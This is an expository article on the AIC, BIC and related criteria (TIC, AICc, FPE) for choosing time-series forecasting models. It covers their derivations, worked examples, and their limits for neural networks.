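# AIC and BIC for choosing forecasting models, and why they fail for large neural networks

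## Why a good fit to the past is a poor guide to forecasts

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are formulas for choosing among statistical models of the same data. Each scores a fitted model by adding a measure of how badly it fits to a penalty that grows with the number of quantities the modeller had to estimate, and a lower score is better. Hirotugu Akaike presented AIC at a symposium in 1971, and Gideon Schwarz published BIC in 1978. Forecasters had good reason to adopt them, since a firm may need monthly forecasts for a thousand product lines, too many to choose each model by hand. The handbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) lists information criteria among the automatic ways to choose a model within two popular families, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

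The plain forms of AIC and BIC take almost no effort to compute, even for a network with a billion parameters, but the result no longer has the meaning that justified its use for small models. Statisticians have developed corrected versions that keep some of that meaning, but these either require a great deal of computation or hold only under special conditions.

### Models and their parameters

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as monthly sales or quarterly inflation. A forecasting model is a rule that predicts the next value of the series from past values and sometimes other information, such as prices or holidays. It often gives a probability distribution around the prediction as well. The rule contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and fitting the model means finding the parameter values that bring its predictions closest to the recorded history.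 Here n is the number of observations used in the fit, and k is the number of parameters.

In an autoregression the next value is a weighted sum of the last few:

yₜ = c + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + φ₂yₜ₋₂ + … + φₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a random error with variance σ², the earlier values are called lags, and the model with p lags is called AR(p). ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models can also describe the changes in a series instead of its level, which helps when the level drifts, and can include past errors as well as past values. An ARIMA(p, d, q) model differences the series d times, then uses p lags and q past errors.

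Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of the whole past in which the weights shrink geometrically with age. The simplest version has the update fₜ₊₁ = αyₜ + (1 − α)fₜ, where f is the forecast and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, the latest value gets a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the next 0.147. Richer versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, and the family now usually carries the label ETS, for error, trend and seasonality. For decades these were recipes that produced a forecast and no probabilities. As Juan Ramón Trapero Arenas recounts in the review *Forecasting* (2020), Rob Hyndman and colleagues recast them in 2002 as full statistical models, and only then could anyone compute an AIC for them. (The families overlap: the simplest exponential smoothing model is also an ARIMA(0,1,1).)

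A neural network passes its inputs through layers of nodes. Each node in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the values that reach it, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. The output node combines the results into a forecast. The weights and constants are the parameters, and training gradually adjusts them to reduce the error. When the inputs are lags, the network closely resembles an autoregression (AR). R Documentation's *NNETAR*, which describes a forecasting function for the statistical software R, compares the function's model to an AR model, but with non-linear functions. The function trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their forecasts.

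Even a small neural network has many parameters. A worked example in the course chapter *Neural Networks for Time Series* has 16 inputs, 8 hidden nodes and one output. This gives it 145 weights, 17 for each hidden node and 9 for the output, including constants. A linear model on the same 16 inputs would have 18 parameters, including a constant and the error variance. The large forecasting networks of the 2020s are much larger, with millions and sometimes hundreds of millions of weights, and they train on many series at once.

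### The likelihood

AIC and BIC both measure fit by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a model with given parameter values. Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. If the model's probability of heads is 1/2, the likelihood is 0.125. Changing that probability to 2/3 raises the likelihood to 0.148. No other value gives a higher likelihood, so 2/3 is the maximum likelihood estimate.

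For measurements on a continuous scale, the likelihood uses probability densities instead of probabilities. The likelihood of a time series is the density of the first value multiplied by the density of each later value given all the values before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, treat minus the logarithm of each term as the model's loss on that observation. The log-likelihood is therefore a total score for the model's one-step forecasts, but the forecaster chose the parameters after seeing the whole series.

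If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood reduces to something more familiar. Let SSE be the sum of the squared one-step errors. Then

ln L = −(n/2) ln(2πσ²) − SSE/(2σ²)

(In an autoregression the first p values serve only as inputs, so n counts the values that the model predicts.) Whatever σ² is, the coefficients that make this largest are the ones that make SSE smallest, so maximum likelihood and least squares pick the same coefficients. That leaves the variance. Rodríguez puts the least-squares fit into the formula, differentiates with respect to σ² and sets the result to zero, which gives an estimated variance of SSE/n. Putting that back in turns the last term into −n/2, and the maximised log-likelihood becomes, in the form that The Book of Statistical Proofs gives,

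ln L̂ = −(n/2) ln(SSE/n) − (n/2)[1 + ln(2π)]

Multiply by −2:

−2 ln L̂ = n ln(SSE/n) + n[1 + ln(2π)]

The second term depends only on n, so it is the same for every model of the same n observations and cancels in any comparison between them. The remaining term, n ln(SSE/n), falls by roughly n/100 for each 1% cut in the squared error, whatever the units of the data.

Neural networks can have a likelihood too. A network that minimises squared error fits the same normal-error model, if one supplies the variance. Other networks produce a distribution directly. Tim Januschowski, also in *Forecasting*, gives the example of DeepAR, whose outputs are the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value. The plain criteria are easy to compute in both cases because the likelihood is available.

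### Overfitting

Adding a fourth lag to a three-lag autoregression fitted by least squares cannot raise the SSE, provided both models predict the same dates. The larger model includes the smaller one as the case where the fourth coefficient is zero, and least squares picks the coefficients with the lowest SSE. In practice, SSE nearly always falls a little, even when the fourth lag has no real connection with the series, because the lag will match some accidental pattern in the errors. The fit keeps improving as more lags are added, and SSE generally reaches zero when there are as many free coefficients as observations.

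Adding parameters to a model can improve its fit to past data while making its forecasts worse. Ding and colleagues simulated series of 100, 500, 2,000 and 3,000 observations from an autoregression with three lags, then fitted models with 1 to 15 lags. They measured in-sample error on the data used for fitting and out-of-sample error on new data from the same process. Averaged over 50 repetitions, the in-sample error fell with every added lag at every length, while the out-of-sample error was lowest at three lags and rose from there.

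Why should a useless lag do harm, when its true coefficient is zero and the estimate ought to land near zero? Because near zero isn't zero, and each small mistake in a coefficient feeds into the forecast. There is a formula for the damage in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*. In a long series, estimating p lag coefficients adds about (p/N)σ² to the expected squared error of the next forecast, where N is n minus the largest number of lags under consideration. Leaving out lags that matter adds a second amount, which shrinks as p grows. For the simulation's shortest series N is 85, so estimation costs about 3.5 per cent of σ² with three lags and nearly 18 per cent with fifteen. At 3,000 observations, fifteen lags cost half a per cent. (The same approximation covers both forecasts for a fresh series, which is what the simulation measured, and forecasts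 that continue the series at hand, which is what a forecaster needs.)

The best number of lags for forecasting depends on how much data there is, and it may differ from the true number. Ding and colleagues ran a second simulation in which the true process had ten lags. The ten-lag model forecast best with 2,000 and 3,000 observations, but a smaller, wrong model beat it with 100 and 500. In a third simulation, the data came from a moving-average process that no finite autoregression reproduces exactly, and the best number of lags increased with the length of the series.

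Statisticians describe the same trade-off by splitting a forecast's expected squared error into noise that no model can remove, variance from estimating parameters, and the square of the bias that comes from a model too simple for the process. Extra complexity lowers the bias and raises the variance, so the total error first falls and then rises as the model grows more complex. Michał Rubaszek, in his part of *Forecasting*, cites a case in which estimating even one coefficient tends to add more error than it removes. For series in which a shock takes more than two years to fade by half, Ca' Zorzi and colleagues (2016) proved that an AR(1) with its coefficient fixed in advance, at a value that corresponds to a half-life of five years, tends to forecast better than an AR(1) with its coefficient estimated from the data. A random walk, which predicts no change, also tends to forecast better than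 the estimated AR(1) for these series.

In-sample error can't show whether a simple or a complex model will forecast better, because among nested models the largest always has the lowest in-sample error. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, warns forecasters against using within-sample fit to pick the most accurate time-series model. This doesn't mean that small models always forecast better. Rubaszek reads the early M competitions, public contests in which forecasting methods compete on large sets of series, as favouring simple methods, and the fourth as leaning towards complex ones.

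A close fit to past data can also mislead because the world changes, regardless of how many parameters the model has. In the same review as Rubaszek, David Hendry traces systematic forecast failure to mismeasuring the series' value when the forecast begins and to unforeseen jumps in its level. Even a model with exactly the right lags will miss a jump caused by a pandemic. Neither AIC nor BIC protects against such changes, because both assume that new data will come from the same process as the old.

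### Two ways out

One remedy is to keep the in-sample score and correct it for the advantage that extra parameters give. AIC and BIC both do this, with different corrections:

AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2k

BIC = −2 ln L̂ + k ln n

With normal errors, n ln(SSE/n) can replace the first term. The error variance counts as a parameter, so an AR(p) with a constant has k = p + 2. BIC has a heavier penalty than AIC once n reaches 8, because ln n then exceeds 2. This covers practically any series worth modelling, so when the two criteria disagree, BIC selects the smaller model.

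Suppose an extra lag cuts the SSE by 3 per cent in a series of 100 observations. The first term of both criteria falls by 3.05. The penalty for the new parameter is 2 in AIC and 4.61 in BIC, so AIC falls and BIC rises. A forecaster using AIC would therefore keep the lag, while one using BIC would drop it. An extra lag must cut the SSE by more than 2 per cent to lower AIC and 4.5 per cent to lower BIC. With 1,000 observations, these thresholds drop to 0.2 and 0.7 per cent, which fits the finding that longer series can support larger models.

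The other remedy is to score each model on data that was not used to fit it. For a time series, that normally means fitting to the earlier stretch and forecasting the later one, often repeatedly, with the dividing date moving forward each time. This leaves less data for fitting. Five years of monthly sales come to 60 values, and if the forecaster sets aside the last year, 48 remain for fitting and only 12 forecast errors are available for comparing the models, so the choice depends heavily on chance. A penalty lets the forecaster use every observation for fitting, which is its main advantage for short series.

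The penalties 2k and k ln n are the right size only under certain conditions. AIC's penalty comes from an estimate of how well a fitted model will do on new data, and BIC's comes from an approximation to the probability of the data under the model. Both derivations assume that k is small relative to n and that the likelihood has a single well-defined peak at the fitted parameters. An AR(3) with a few hundred observations comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. A network with more weights than observations does not, and may well fit its training data exactly. As its SSE falls to zero, n ln(SSE/n) goes to minus infinity, and no finite penalty can offset this. Scoring on later data works the same way for an AR(3) and a network with a hundred million weights, as long as the later data are new to the model. That can be hard to guarantee for a network already trained on a large collection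 of public series.

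## AIC: estimating how a model will do on new data

On average, a fitted model does better on its training data than on new data from the same process, and AIC's penalty is Akaike's estimate of how much better. In large samples, this difference depends only on the number of parameters if the model is close to correct. In 1976, Kei Takeuchi derived a version without that assumption, the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC). TIC replaces the parameter count with a quantity that also depends on how the model is wrong, and it reduces to AIC when the model is correct.

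### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Akaike needed a measure of the distance between a model and the process that generates the data, and he used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let g be the true distribution of an observation Y, and f the model's distribution. The divergence, from which Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, also starts, is

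D(g, f) = E[ln g(Y)] − E[ln f(Y)]

where E is an average over the true distribution. (For a time series, read f(Y) as the density that the model gives to the next value, given the earlier ones.) The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Take a fair coin and a model that puts the probability of heads at 2/3. The average log-probability of a toss is −0.693 under the true distribution and −0.752 under the model, so the divergence is 0.059.

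We can't compute D for a real series because we don't know g. But the first term doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when we compare candidates. To rank models by their divergence from the truth, we therefore only need to estimate E[ln f(Y)], the expected log-likelihood of a new observation, for each model.

The obvious estimate of how a model will do on new data is its average log-likelihood on the data at hand. This is right on average if the parameter values were chosen in advance. If they were fitted, the estimate is too high because the same data are used both to estimate the model and to evaluate it, as *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) explains.

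If the coin in the earlier example of three tosses is fair, the maximum likelihood estimate of 2/3 beats the true value of 1/2 by 0.170 in log-likelihood on those tosses. But on three new tosses it would do worse than 1/2 by 0.177 on average. The derivation of AIC shows why the two amounts are nearly equal and how large they tend to be.

### The size of the correction

Let the loss on an observation be −ln f. R(θ) is the expected loss on a new observation when the parameters are θ, and R̂(θ) is the average loss on the n training observations. The expected loss is lowest at θ*, and the training loss is lowest at θ̂, the maximum likelihood estimate. The forecaster knows R̂(θ̂) and wants to know R(θ̂). The difference between them is the generalisation gap.

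Two matrices determine its size. H, the matrix of second derivatives of R at θ*, measures curvature, or how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. C, the covariance matrix of the gradient of the loss on a single observation at θ*, measures how much that gradient varies from one observation to the next. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) call H a curvature matrix and C a noise matrix, and criticise earlier estimates of the generalisation gap for using curvature alone.

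Assume that R is smooth and has one isolated minimum, at θ*. If n is large relative to k, the estimate lands close to θ*, where a quadratic approximates R well. The slope is zero at the minimum, so with d = θ̂ − θ*,

R(θ̂) ≈ R(θ*) + ½ dᵀHd

This is what estimation error costs on new data. (For a correct model, the extra term is also the local approximation to the Kullback-Leibler divergence that *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) gives.)

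Now expand the training loss around θ̂. Its slope there is zero, provided the fitting procedure really did reach the minimum, and with many observations its curvature is close to H:

R̂(θ*) ≈ R̂(θ̂) + ½ dᵀHd

So the estimate makes the training loss too low by the same amount that it makes the loss on new data too high. That is the near-equality in the coin example. Because θ* doesn't depend on the sample, R̂(θ*) equals R(θ*) on average, and combining the two expansions gives

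E[R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] ≈ E[dᵀHd]

Kitagawa warns that the difference between R̂(θ*) and R(θ*) is zero on average but noisy, with a variance that grows in proportion to n for the total log-likelihood. The AIC of a single model is therefore a poor estimate of that model's loss. Comparisons between similar models are much less noisy, since most of the noise is shared and cancels, as long as both models predict the same observations.

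The remaining task is to find the size of d. Near θ* the slope of the training loss changes by about Hd, and at θ̂ it must be zero, so

d ≈ −H⁻¹∇R̂(θ*)

This step requires an invertible H, which means that the expected loss must curve upwards in every direction. The gradient ∇R̂(θ*) is an average of n terms, each with mean zero. If the observations are independent, its covariance is C/n, and the covariance of d is H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n. The average of dᵀHd is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of H times that covariance:

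E[dᵀHd] ≈ tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/n = tr(H⁻¹C)/n

The result is

expected loss per new observation ≈ training loss + tr(H⁻¹C)/n

Multiplying by 2n puts it on the usual scale:

TIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2 tr(H⁻¹C)

The trace can differ from the number of parameters, as an example adapted from Thomas and colleagues shows. A modeller estimates the mean of some independent measurements using a normal model with its variance fixed at 1. Then H is 1, and C is the true variance of the data. If the true variance is 4, the trace is 4, so this one parameter widens the gap as much as four parameters would in a correct model.

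### From TIC to AIC

When the model is correct, C and H are equal. A density integrates to 1 whatever the parameter values, so the derivatives of that integral are zero. Differentiating twice shows that the average second derivative of −ln f equals the average product of its gradients, if one averages over the model's own distribution. H and C average over the true distribution. If that is also the model's distribution at θ*, the two matrices coincide, H⁻¹C is the identity matrix, and its trace is k. TIC becomes

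AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2k

How wrong is k when the model isn't correct? Kitagawa fitted a normal distribution, with its mean and variance as parameters, to data from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails. For this model the trace is half of one plus the kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is 3 for normal data and 6 for Laplace data. The correct penalty is therefore 3.5 in large samples, while k is 2. Simulation gave the actual gap, here in total log-likelihood:

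| n | Actual gap | Count used by AIC | Average trace estimated from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.87 | 2 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 3.57 | 2 | 3.17 |
| 400 | 3.52 | 2 | 3.40 |
| 1,600 | 3.50 | 2 | 3.47 |

TIC does better than AIC at every length in this case, but it needs a few hundred observations to get close to the actual gap. It requires an estimate of the data's fourth moment, and estimates from small samples tend to be too low and vary a lot. On normal data with n = 25, the estimated trace averaged 1.88 against an actual gap of 2.27, so using 2, as AIC does, would have been better.

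*Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) argues for AIC in general on the grounds that the estimated trace has a large variance, while k has none. The paper also argues that AIC can work well among incorrect models, even though its derivation assumes a correct one. If one model is further from the truth than another, its deficit in log-likelihood grows in proportion to n and eventually outweighs any error in the penalty. This argument is reassuring when some candidates are clearly worse than others, but it helps less in choosing between two models that are about equally wrong, because the penalty then determines the choice.

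Simulations with time series also give some support to using the plain parameter count, k. *Multivariate Continuous-Time Autoregressive Moving Average Processes for Astronomical Multiband Time Series* (2026) compares AICc, a version of AIC for small samples, with a TIC-type criterion that estimates the effective number of parameters. AICc found the correct model order in 82.7 per cent of cases, while the other criterion found it in 67.1 per cent and tended to choose the most flexible candidate. However, *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* reports that using an estimated trace can improve choices in small samples even when the models are correct. Still, k is often the safer choice for small forecasting models.

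### What the derivation assumes

AIC's penalty depends on six conditions:

- There is a single best parameter value. The expected loss has one isolated minimum, and it doesn't lie on the edge of the permitted range.
- The loss has curvature in every direction. It is smooth, H is invertible, and no combination of parameters can change without raising the expected loss.
- The fit reaches the minimum of the training loss. The modeller uses maximum likelihood, without a penalty on the parameters and without stopping early.
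- There are many observations per parameter. Otherwise the estimate may land too far from the best value for the quadratic approximations to hold.
- The model is close to the truth, so that H and C are nearly equal. TIC does without this condition but needs the other five.
- The observations are independent, or they come from a stationary process, one whose statistical properties stay the same over time, with dependence that fades as the gap between dates grows. The new data come from the same process.

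When one of these conditions fails, AIC loses its justification, but it may still give a reasonable answer. Kitagawa gives an example using the Laplace distribution, for which maximum likelihood amounts to minimising absolute errors. As the centre of the distribution moves, the log-likelihood has a kink at every data point and no curvature between the kinks, so H isn't invertible and the formula for TIC can't be used. A direct calculation of the gap showed that AIC's parameter count was still a fairly good approximation when the data came from a Laplace distribution.

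The values of a time series are almost never independent, but the derivation used independence only to show that the covariance of the average gradient is C/n. If the model gives the correct distribution for each next value, the gradient of each new loss has mean zero whatever happened before, so gradients at different dates are uncorrelated and C/n is still right. *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models* (2018) extends the argument to models in which an unobserved state drives the series, again assuming that the model is correct. If the model is wrong and its errors remain correlated, C has to include the covariances between gradients at different dates, and k may be too small or too large.

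### Final prediction error

Before AIC, Akaike had published a narrower criterion for autoregressions, the final prediction error (FPE), in 1969. It makes the same correction in units of squared error. The estimation cost described earlier brings the expected squared error of a forecast with p lags to about σ²(1 + p/n). Estimation also makes the average squared residual too small, at about σ²(1 − p/n). To get from the residuals to the forecast error, one multiplies by the ratio of the two:

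FPE = (SSE/n) × (n + p)/(n − p)

This factor applies to a series with mean zero. Estimating a constant adds 1 to p. With 100 observations and three lags, the factor is 103/97, so the forecaster should expect a squared error about 6 per cent higher than the in-sample error.

Taking the logarithm of FPE and multiplying by n gives n ln(SSE/n) plus a term close to 2p when p is small relative to n. Apart from a constant, this is AIC. The two criteria nearly always select the same number of lags in long series. *Sharp oracle inequalities and universality of the AIC and FPE* (Jirak and Köstenberger, 2024) treats both as slight variations on a third criterion, (n + 2p) × SSE/n, which Ritei Shibata studied in 1980. AIC is more general than FPE because it applies to any model with a likelihood.

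### AICc for small samples

The approximation behind 2k gets worse as k approaches n. For linear regression with normal errors and an unknown error variance, statisticians can calculate the average gap exactly if the model is correct, and the penalty comes to 2k × n/(n − k − 1). The usual way to write the result is as AIC plus an extra term:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Kitagawa's simulations on normal data confirm the size of the correction. With two parameters and 25 observations, the simulated gap was 2.272, compared with 2.273 for half the AICc penalty and 2 for half the AIC penalty.

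Nariaki Sugiura derived the correction for regression in 1978, and Hurvich and Tsai (1989), in *Regression and time series model selection in small samples*, extended it to autoregressions. Hurvich and Tsai found that AICc chose the order better than other criteria that are equally efficient in large samples, when the true order was finite. They recommend it when the sample is small or when k is a moderate to large fraction of n. For example, with four years of monthly data and ten parameters, the AIC penalty is 20 and the AICc penalty is almost 26. With 1,000 observations and the same ten parameters, the extra term is only 0.2.

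DelSole and Tippett (2021), in *Correcting the corrected AIC*, point out that the derivation of AICc assumes the predictors have the same values in the new data as in the training data. In an autoregression the predictors are past values of the series, so they differ in new data. This raises the expected error, and AICc can still penalize parameters too little. AICc also doesn't work for models with as many parameters as observations, because its extra term becomes infinite at k = n − 1 and is negative for larger k, which would reward a model for its parameters.

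### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster fits autoregressions with one to four lags to the same 100 dates. She needs 104 values of the series, because the four-lag model uses the four values before the first date to predict it. As before, k = p + 2, and AIC here is n ln(SSE/n) + 2k, without the constant that depends only on n. The SSE figures below are invented, and the other columns are calculated from them.

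| Model | k | SSE | n ln(SSE/n) | AIC | AICc | FPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 3 | 130.0 | 26.24 | 32.24 | 32.49 | 1.3531 |
| AR(2) | 4 | 118.0 | 16.55 | 24.55 | 24.97 | 1.2530 |
| AR(3) | 5 | 112.0 | 11.33 | 21.33 | 21.97 | 1.2133 |
| AR(4) | 6 | 109.7 | 9.26 | 21.26 | 22.16 | 1.2125 |

The second and third lags are clearly worth including. The second lowers the first term of AIC by 9.7 and the third lowers it by 5.2, while the penalty for each is 2. The fourth lag reduces SSE by 2.05 per cent, which lowers the first term by 2.07, slightly more than the penalty. AIC is therefore lowest at four lags, as is FPE. The AICc penalty for the fourth lag is about 2.27, so AICc is lowest at three.

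The forecaster should give this disagreement little weight. Even if the fourth lag were useless, its effect on AIC would vary from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the gap between the two models is only 0.07. Their expected losses on new data are practically the same, so she could reasonably use either. AR(1) is 11 points behind, which is too large a gap to dismiss in the same way.

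AIC values are comparable only if they come from the same formula and the same observations, and software functions can use different formulas. Hyndman (2023), in *AIC calculations*, ran the same regression through two functions in R and got an AIC of 275.6 from one and −8.2 from the other, because only one included the constant in the AIC formula. Some works, such as *Recent advances in statistical methodology applied to the Hjort liver index* (2026), also reverse the sign so that higher is better.

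### The link to leave-one-out cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the loss on new data without a penalty. The modeller fits the model n times, omitting a different observation each time, and scores each fit on the omitted observation. Stone (1977) proved in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* that this method chooses the same model as AIC in large samples, if the score is the log-likelihood and each fit uses maximum likelihood.

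We can see why using the matrices H and C. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on observation i, evaluated at the estimate fitted to all the data. Omitting observation i shifts the estimate by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, which raises the loss on that observation by about gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/n. Averaged over observations, the increase is tr(H⁻¹C)/n, which is TIC's correction. If the model is correct, this equals k/n, and the correction reduces to AIC's.

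Leave-one-out cross-validation therefore corrects for a wrong model without requiring estimates of the two matrices, but it requires fitting the model n times. Its agreement with AIC depends on the same conditions, in particular that dropping one observation barely changes the estimate. For a time series, it doesn't reproduce the conditions of real forecasting, because most of the fits use data from after the date they predict.

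### What AIC achieves in choosing lags

Nearly unbiased estimates of each model's loss don't guarantee a good choice, because a model can have the lowest estimate by luck. In 1980 Shibata showed that AIC does choose well in one important setting, where the true process depends on infinitely many past values. Every autoregression with finitely many lags is then an approximation, and the best number of lags grows with n. Shibata proved that as the series gets longer, the excess error of the model AIC selects (its expected squared forecast error above the unavoidable σ²) approaches the lowest excess error available. Statisticians call this property asymptotic efficiency.

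Shibata's proof required independent, normally distributed shocks. Later proofs dropped normality but kept independence, which rules out, for example, financial series in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. Independence is also hard to check because forecasters can't observe the shocks. Jirak and Köstenberger replaced independence with a condition on the series itself. Redrawing one past shock at random would change today's value, and this effect has to fade fast enough as the shock recedes into the past. They also require a stationary series with more than eight finite moments, a maximum number of lags that grows more slowly than √n, and a technical condition on the series' spectrum. Under these conditions AIC and FPE are still asymptotically efficient, and the theorem covers the common models of changing volatility.

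The theorem also bounds how far AIC can fall short in a finite sample, but the bound is loose. Let p* be the best number of lags. With high probability, the excess error of the selected model differs from the best attainable value by at most a fraction 8(p*)^(−δ) of that value, for some positive δ. A related bound in the paper requires δ to be below 1/4. Even at 1/4, the fraction falls below 1 only when p* is above 4,096, far more lags than an ordinary forecasting model would use. For series of realistic length, the case for AIC has to come from simulations and experience. Jirak and Köstenberger's simulations, with 4,000 runs and series of up to about 1,800 values, are encouraging but limited. When the shocks depended on each other over 25 steps instead of 5, the average number of lags that AIC selected less than doubled and stayed well below √n. The paper reports the number of lags selected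 but not the forecast errors.

In a 2025 talk on this work, Köstenberger extended the result to choosing between predictors, such as whether inflation or GDP growth better predicts the return on government bonds. AIC can choose the predictor and the number of lags together, and the number of candidates may grow with the length of the series. But the theorem's guarantee holds only if the best predictor beats all the others by a margin that shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√n.

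These results do not cover the case where the true process has a finite number of lags. In that case, AIC has a fixed chance of including useless lags, however long the series is. Adding one useless parameter raises twice the log-likelihood by a random amount, which exceeds AIC's penalty of 2 in about 16 per cent of large samples. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) gives the same figure. The risk increases with the number of candidates. If a forecaster tests ten useless and unrelated predictors one at a time, the chance that at least one of them lowers AIC is about 82 per cent. For this reason, Gerardos proposes a penalty that grows with the number of candidate terms. BIC's penalty grows with n instead, so its chance of including any given useless parameter shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer.

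## BIC: approximating the probability of the data under a model

BIC estimates how probable the observed data were under the model before anyone fitted its parameters. Its penalty grows with the number of observations, n, because a longer series leaves a narrower range of parameter values that fit well.

### The marginal likelihood

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over parameter values that represents what the modeller believes before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood of a model is its likelihood averaged over the prior. If w(θ) is the prior density,

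marginal likelihood = ∫ L(θ) w(θ) dθ

For the coin that landed heads, heads, tails, a model in which the coin is fair has no parameters to average over, so its marginal likelihood is just its likelihood, 0.125. In a second model, the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible. Its likelihood peaks at 0.148, when the probability of heads is 2/3, but its marginal likelihood is only 1/12, or 0.083, because the average includes values that fit badly, such as 0.1. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, here 1.5 in favour of the fair coin. If the two models were equally plausible before the tosses, the fair coin now has a probability of 60 per cent. The marginal likelihood favours the simpler model here without an explicit penalty, even though the flexible model can fit the data better.

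The marginal likelihood also measures how well a model forecasts. Like the likelihood of a time series, it is a product of one-step forecast probabilities, but each forecast uses only earlier data. It averages over the parameter values, weighting them by the prior and by how well they fit that earlier data. The flexible coin model gives the first head a probability of 1/2, the second head 2/3 and the tail 1/4, and the product is again 1/12.

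### Where k ln n comes from

For most models the integral has no simple formula. Laplace's method approximates it by replacing the likelihood near its peak with a normal curve. Let Ĥ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss at θ̂. The slope is zero there, so

ln L(θ) ≈ ln L̂ − (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀĤ(θ − θ̂)

The peak therefore has the shape of a normal curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n. In a long series the prior hardly changes across such a narrow peak, and its value at θ̂ can stand in for w(θ). What remains is the integral of a normal curve, which has a known value:

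marginal likelihood ≈ L̂ × w(θ̂) × (2π/n)^(k/2) × det(Ĥ)^(−1/2)

Take logarithms and multiply by −2:

−2 ln(marginal likelihood) ≈ −2 ln L̂ + k ln n − 2 ln w(θ̂) − k ln(2π) + ln det Ĥ

The first two terms are BIC. The other three stay bounded as n grows, because θ̂ and Ĥ converge to fixed values, so BIC leaves them out. Ding and colleagues explain the penalty by the volume of the region of parameter values that fit well. This region is about 1/√n wide in each of k directions, so averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the maximised likelihood times a factor proportional to n^(−k/2).

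Suppose a longer run of 100 tosses gives 60 heads. For the flexible model, the exact logarithm of the marginal likelihood is −69.41. Laplace's method with all its terms gives −69.40, and −BIC/2 gives −69.60. For the fair coin, the exact value is −69.31, so the exact Bayes factor favours it by 1.10 to 1, while BIC implies 1.33 to 1. If the share of heads stays at 60 per cent, the terms BIC omits still add up to about 0.2 after a million tosses, but by then the evidence against a fair coin is so large that 0.2 makes no difference.

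(AIC disagrees with BIC about these 100 tosses. Freeing the probability of heads raises twice the log-likelihood by 4.03, more than AIC's penalty of 2 but less than BIC's 4.61.)

The omitted prior can matter more than it does here. If a modeller spreads the prior for a regression coefficient over a range ten times as wide, the marginal likelihood falls to about a tenth, but BIC stays the same. A difference of two or three points in BIC is therefore weak evidence unless the modeller would accept the prior that BIC implicitly uses.

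Another way to derive (k/2) ln n makes the contrast with AIC clearer. In a correct model, estimating k parameters from t observations adds about k/(2t) to the expected loss on the next one. AIC accounts for this added loss at t = n, since the next forecast will use all the data. The marginal likelihood includes the added loss from every forecast since the series began, and k/2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) is roughly (k/2) ln n. Ding and colleagues describe a similar pattern for predictive least squares, Jorma Rissanen's method of adding up squared one-step forecast errors as the series unfolds. It behaves like BIC in long series if the sum starts as early as possible, and like AIC under some conditions if the sum covers only the last small fraction of the series.

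### Assumptions

BIC shares most of AIC's assumptions, including that the likelihood has a single peak and curves down from it in every direction. In many neural networks the peak is a ridge, so k/2 is the wrong multiplier for ln n. Unlike AIC's penalty, BIC's penalty of k ln n is the same whether or not the model is correct, because Laplace's method uses only the curvature of the likelihood.

The new conditions are that the prior must have a positive, finite density around the best parameter values and must not change as data accumulate. The model with the lowest BIC is then approximately the most probable one, provided the models were equally plausible before the data were seen. "Most probable" has its ordinary meaning here only if one of the candidate models is true.

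Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, proved the result for independent observations from an exponential family, a class that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. In a stationary time series the curvature of the log-likelihood also grows in proportion to n, so the same steps apply. Schwarz also assumed a fixed penalty for picking the wrong model, but noted that the penalty could vary if it stayed between two positive bounds. A forecaster's losses don't meet that condition, because one useless lag adds only about σ²/n to the squared error, which shrinks towards zero as the series gets longer.

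Schwarz concluded that AIC could not be asymptotically optimal under his assumptions, and remarked that nobody seemed to have published a proof that it was. Two years later, Shibata published a proof that AIC is asymptotically optimal under different assumptions.

### Consistency and efficiency

Statisticians judge criteria by their consistency and efficiency. A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the smallest correct model approaches 1 as n grows. It is efficient if the ratio of the selected model's excess error to the lowest excess error among the candidates approaches 1, as Shibata proved for AIC. Unlike efficiency, consistency only makes sense if some candidate is correct.

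The definition of efficiency uses excess error because the unavoidable noise would otherwise hide the differences between models. Ding and colleagues give the example of data generated by an AR(2) model. In long series, an AR(3) model has practically the same total squared error as an AR(2), but its excess error is 50% larger because it estimates three coefficients instead of two.

BIC is consistent and AIC isn't. A useless parameter improves the fit by chance, and the improvement exceeds AIC's fixed penalty about 16 per cent of the time, however long the series. It exceeds BIC's penalty, ln n, only about 3 per cent of the time with 100 observations and 0.9 per cent with 1,000. Leaving out a useful lag lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to n, which eventually outweighs any penalty that grows more slowly than n. In ordinary regressions and autoregressions, a criterion is therefore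 consistent if its penalty per parameter goes to infinity more slowly than n.

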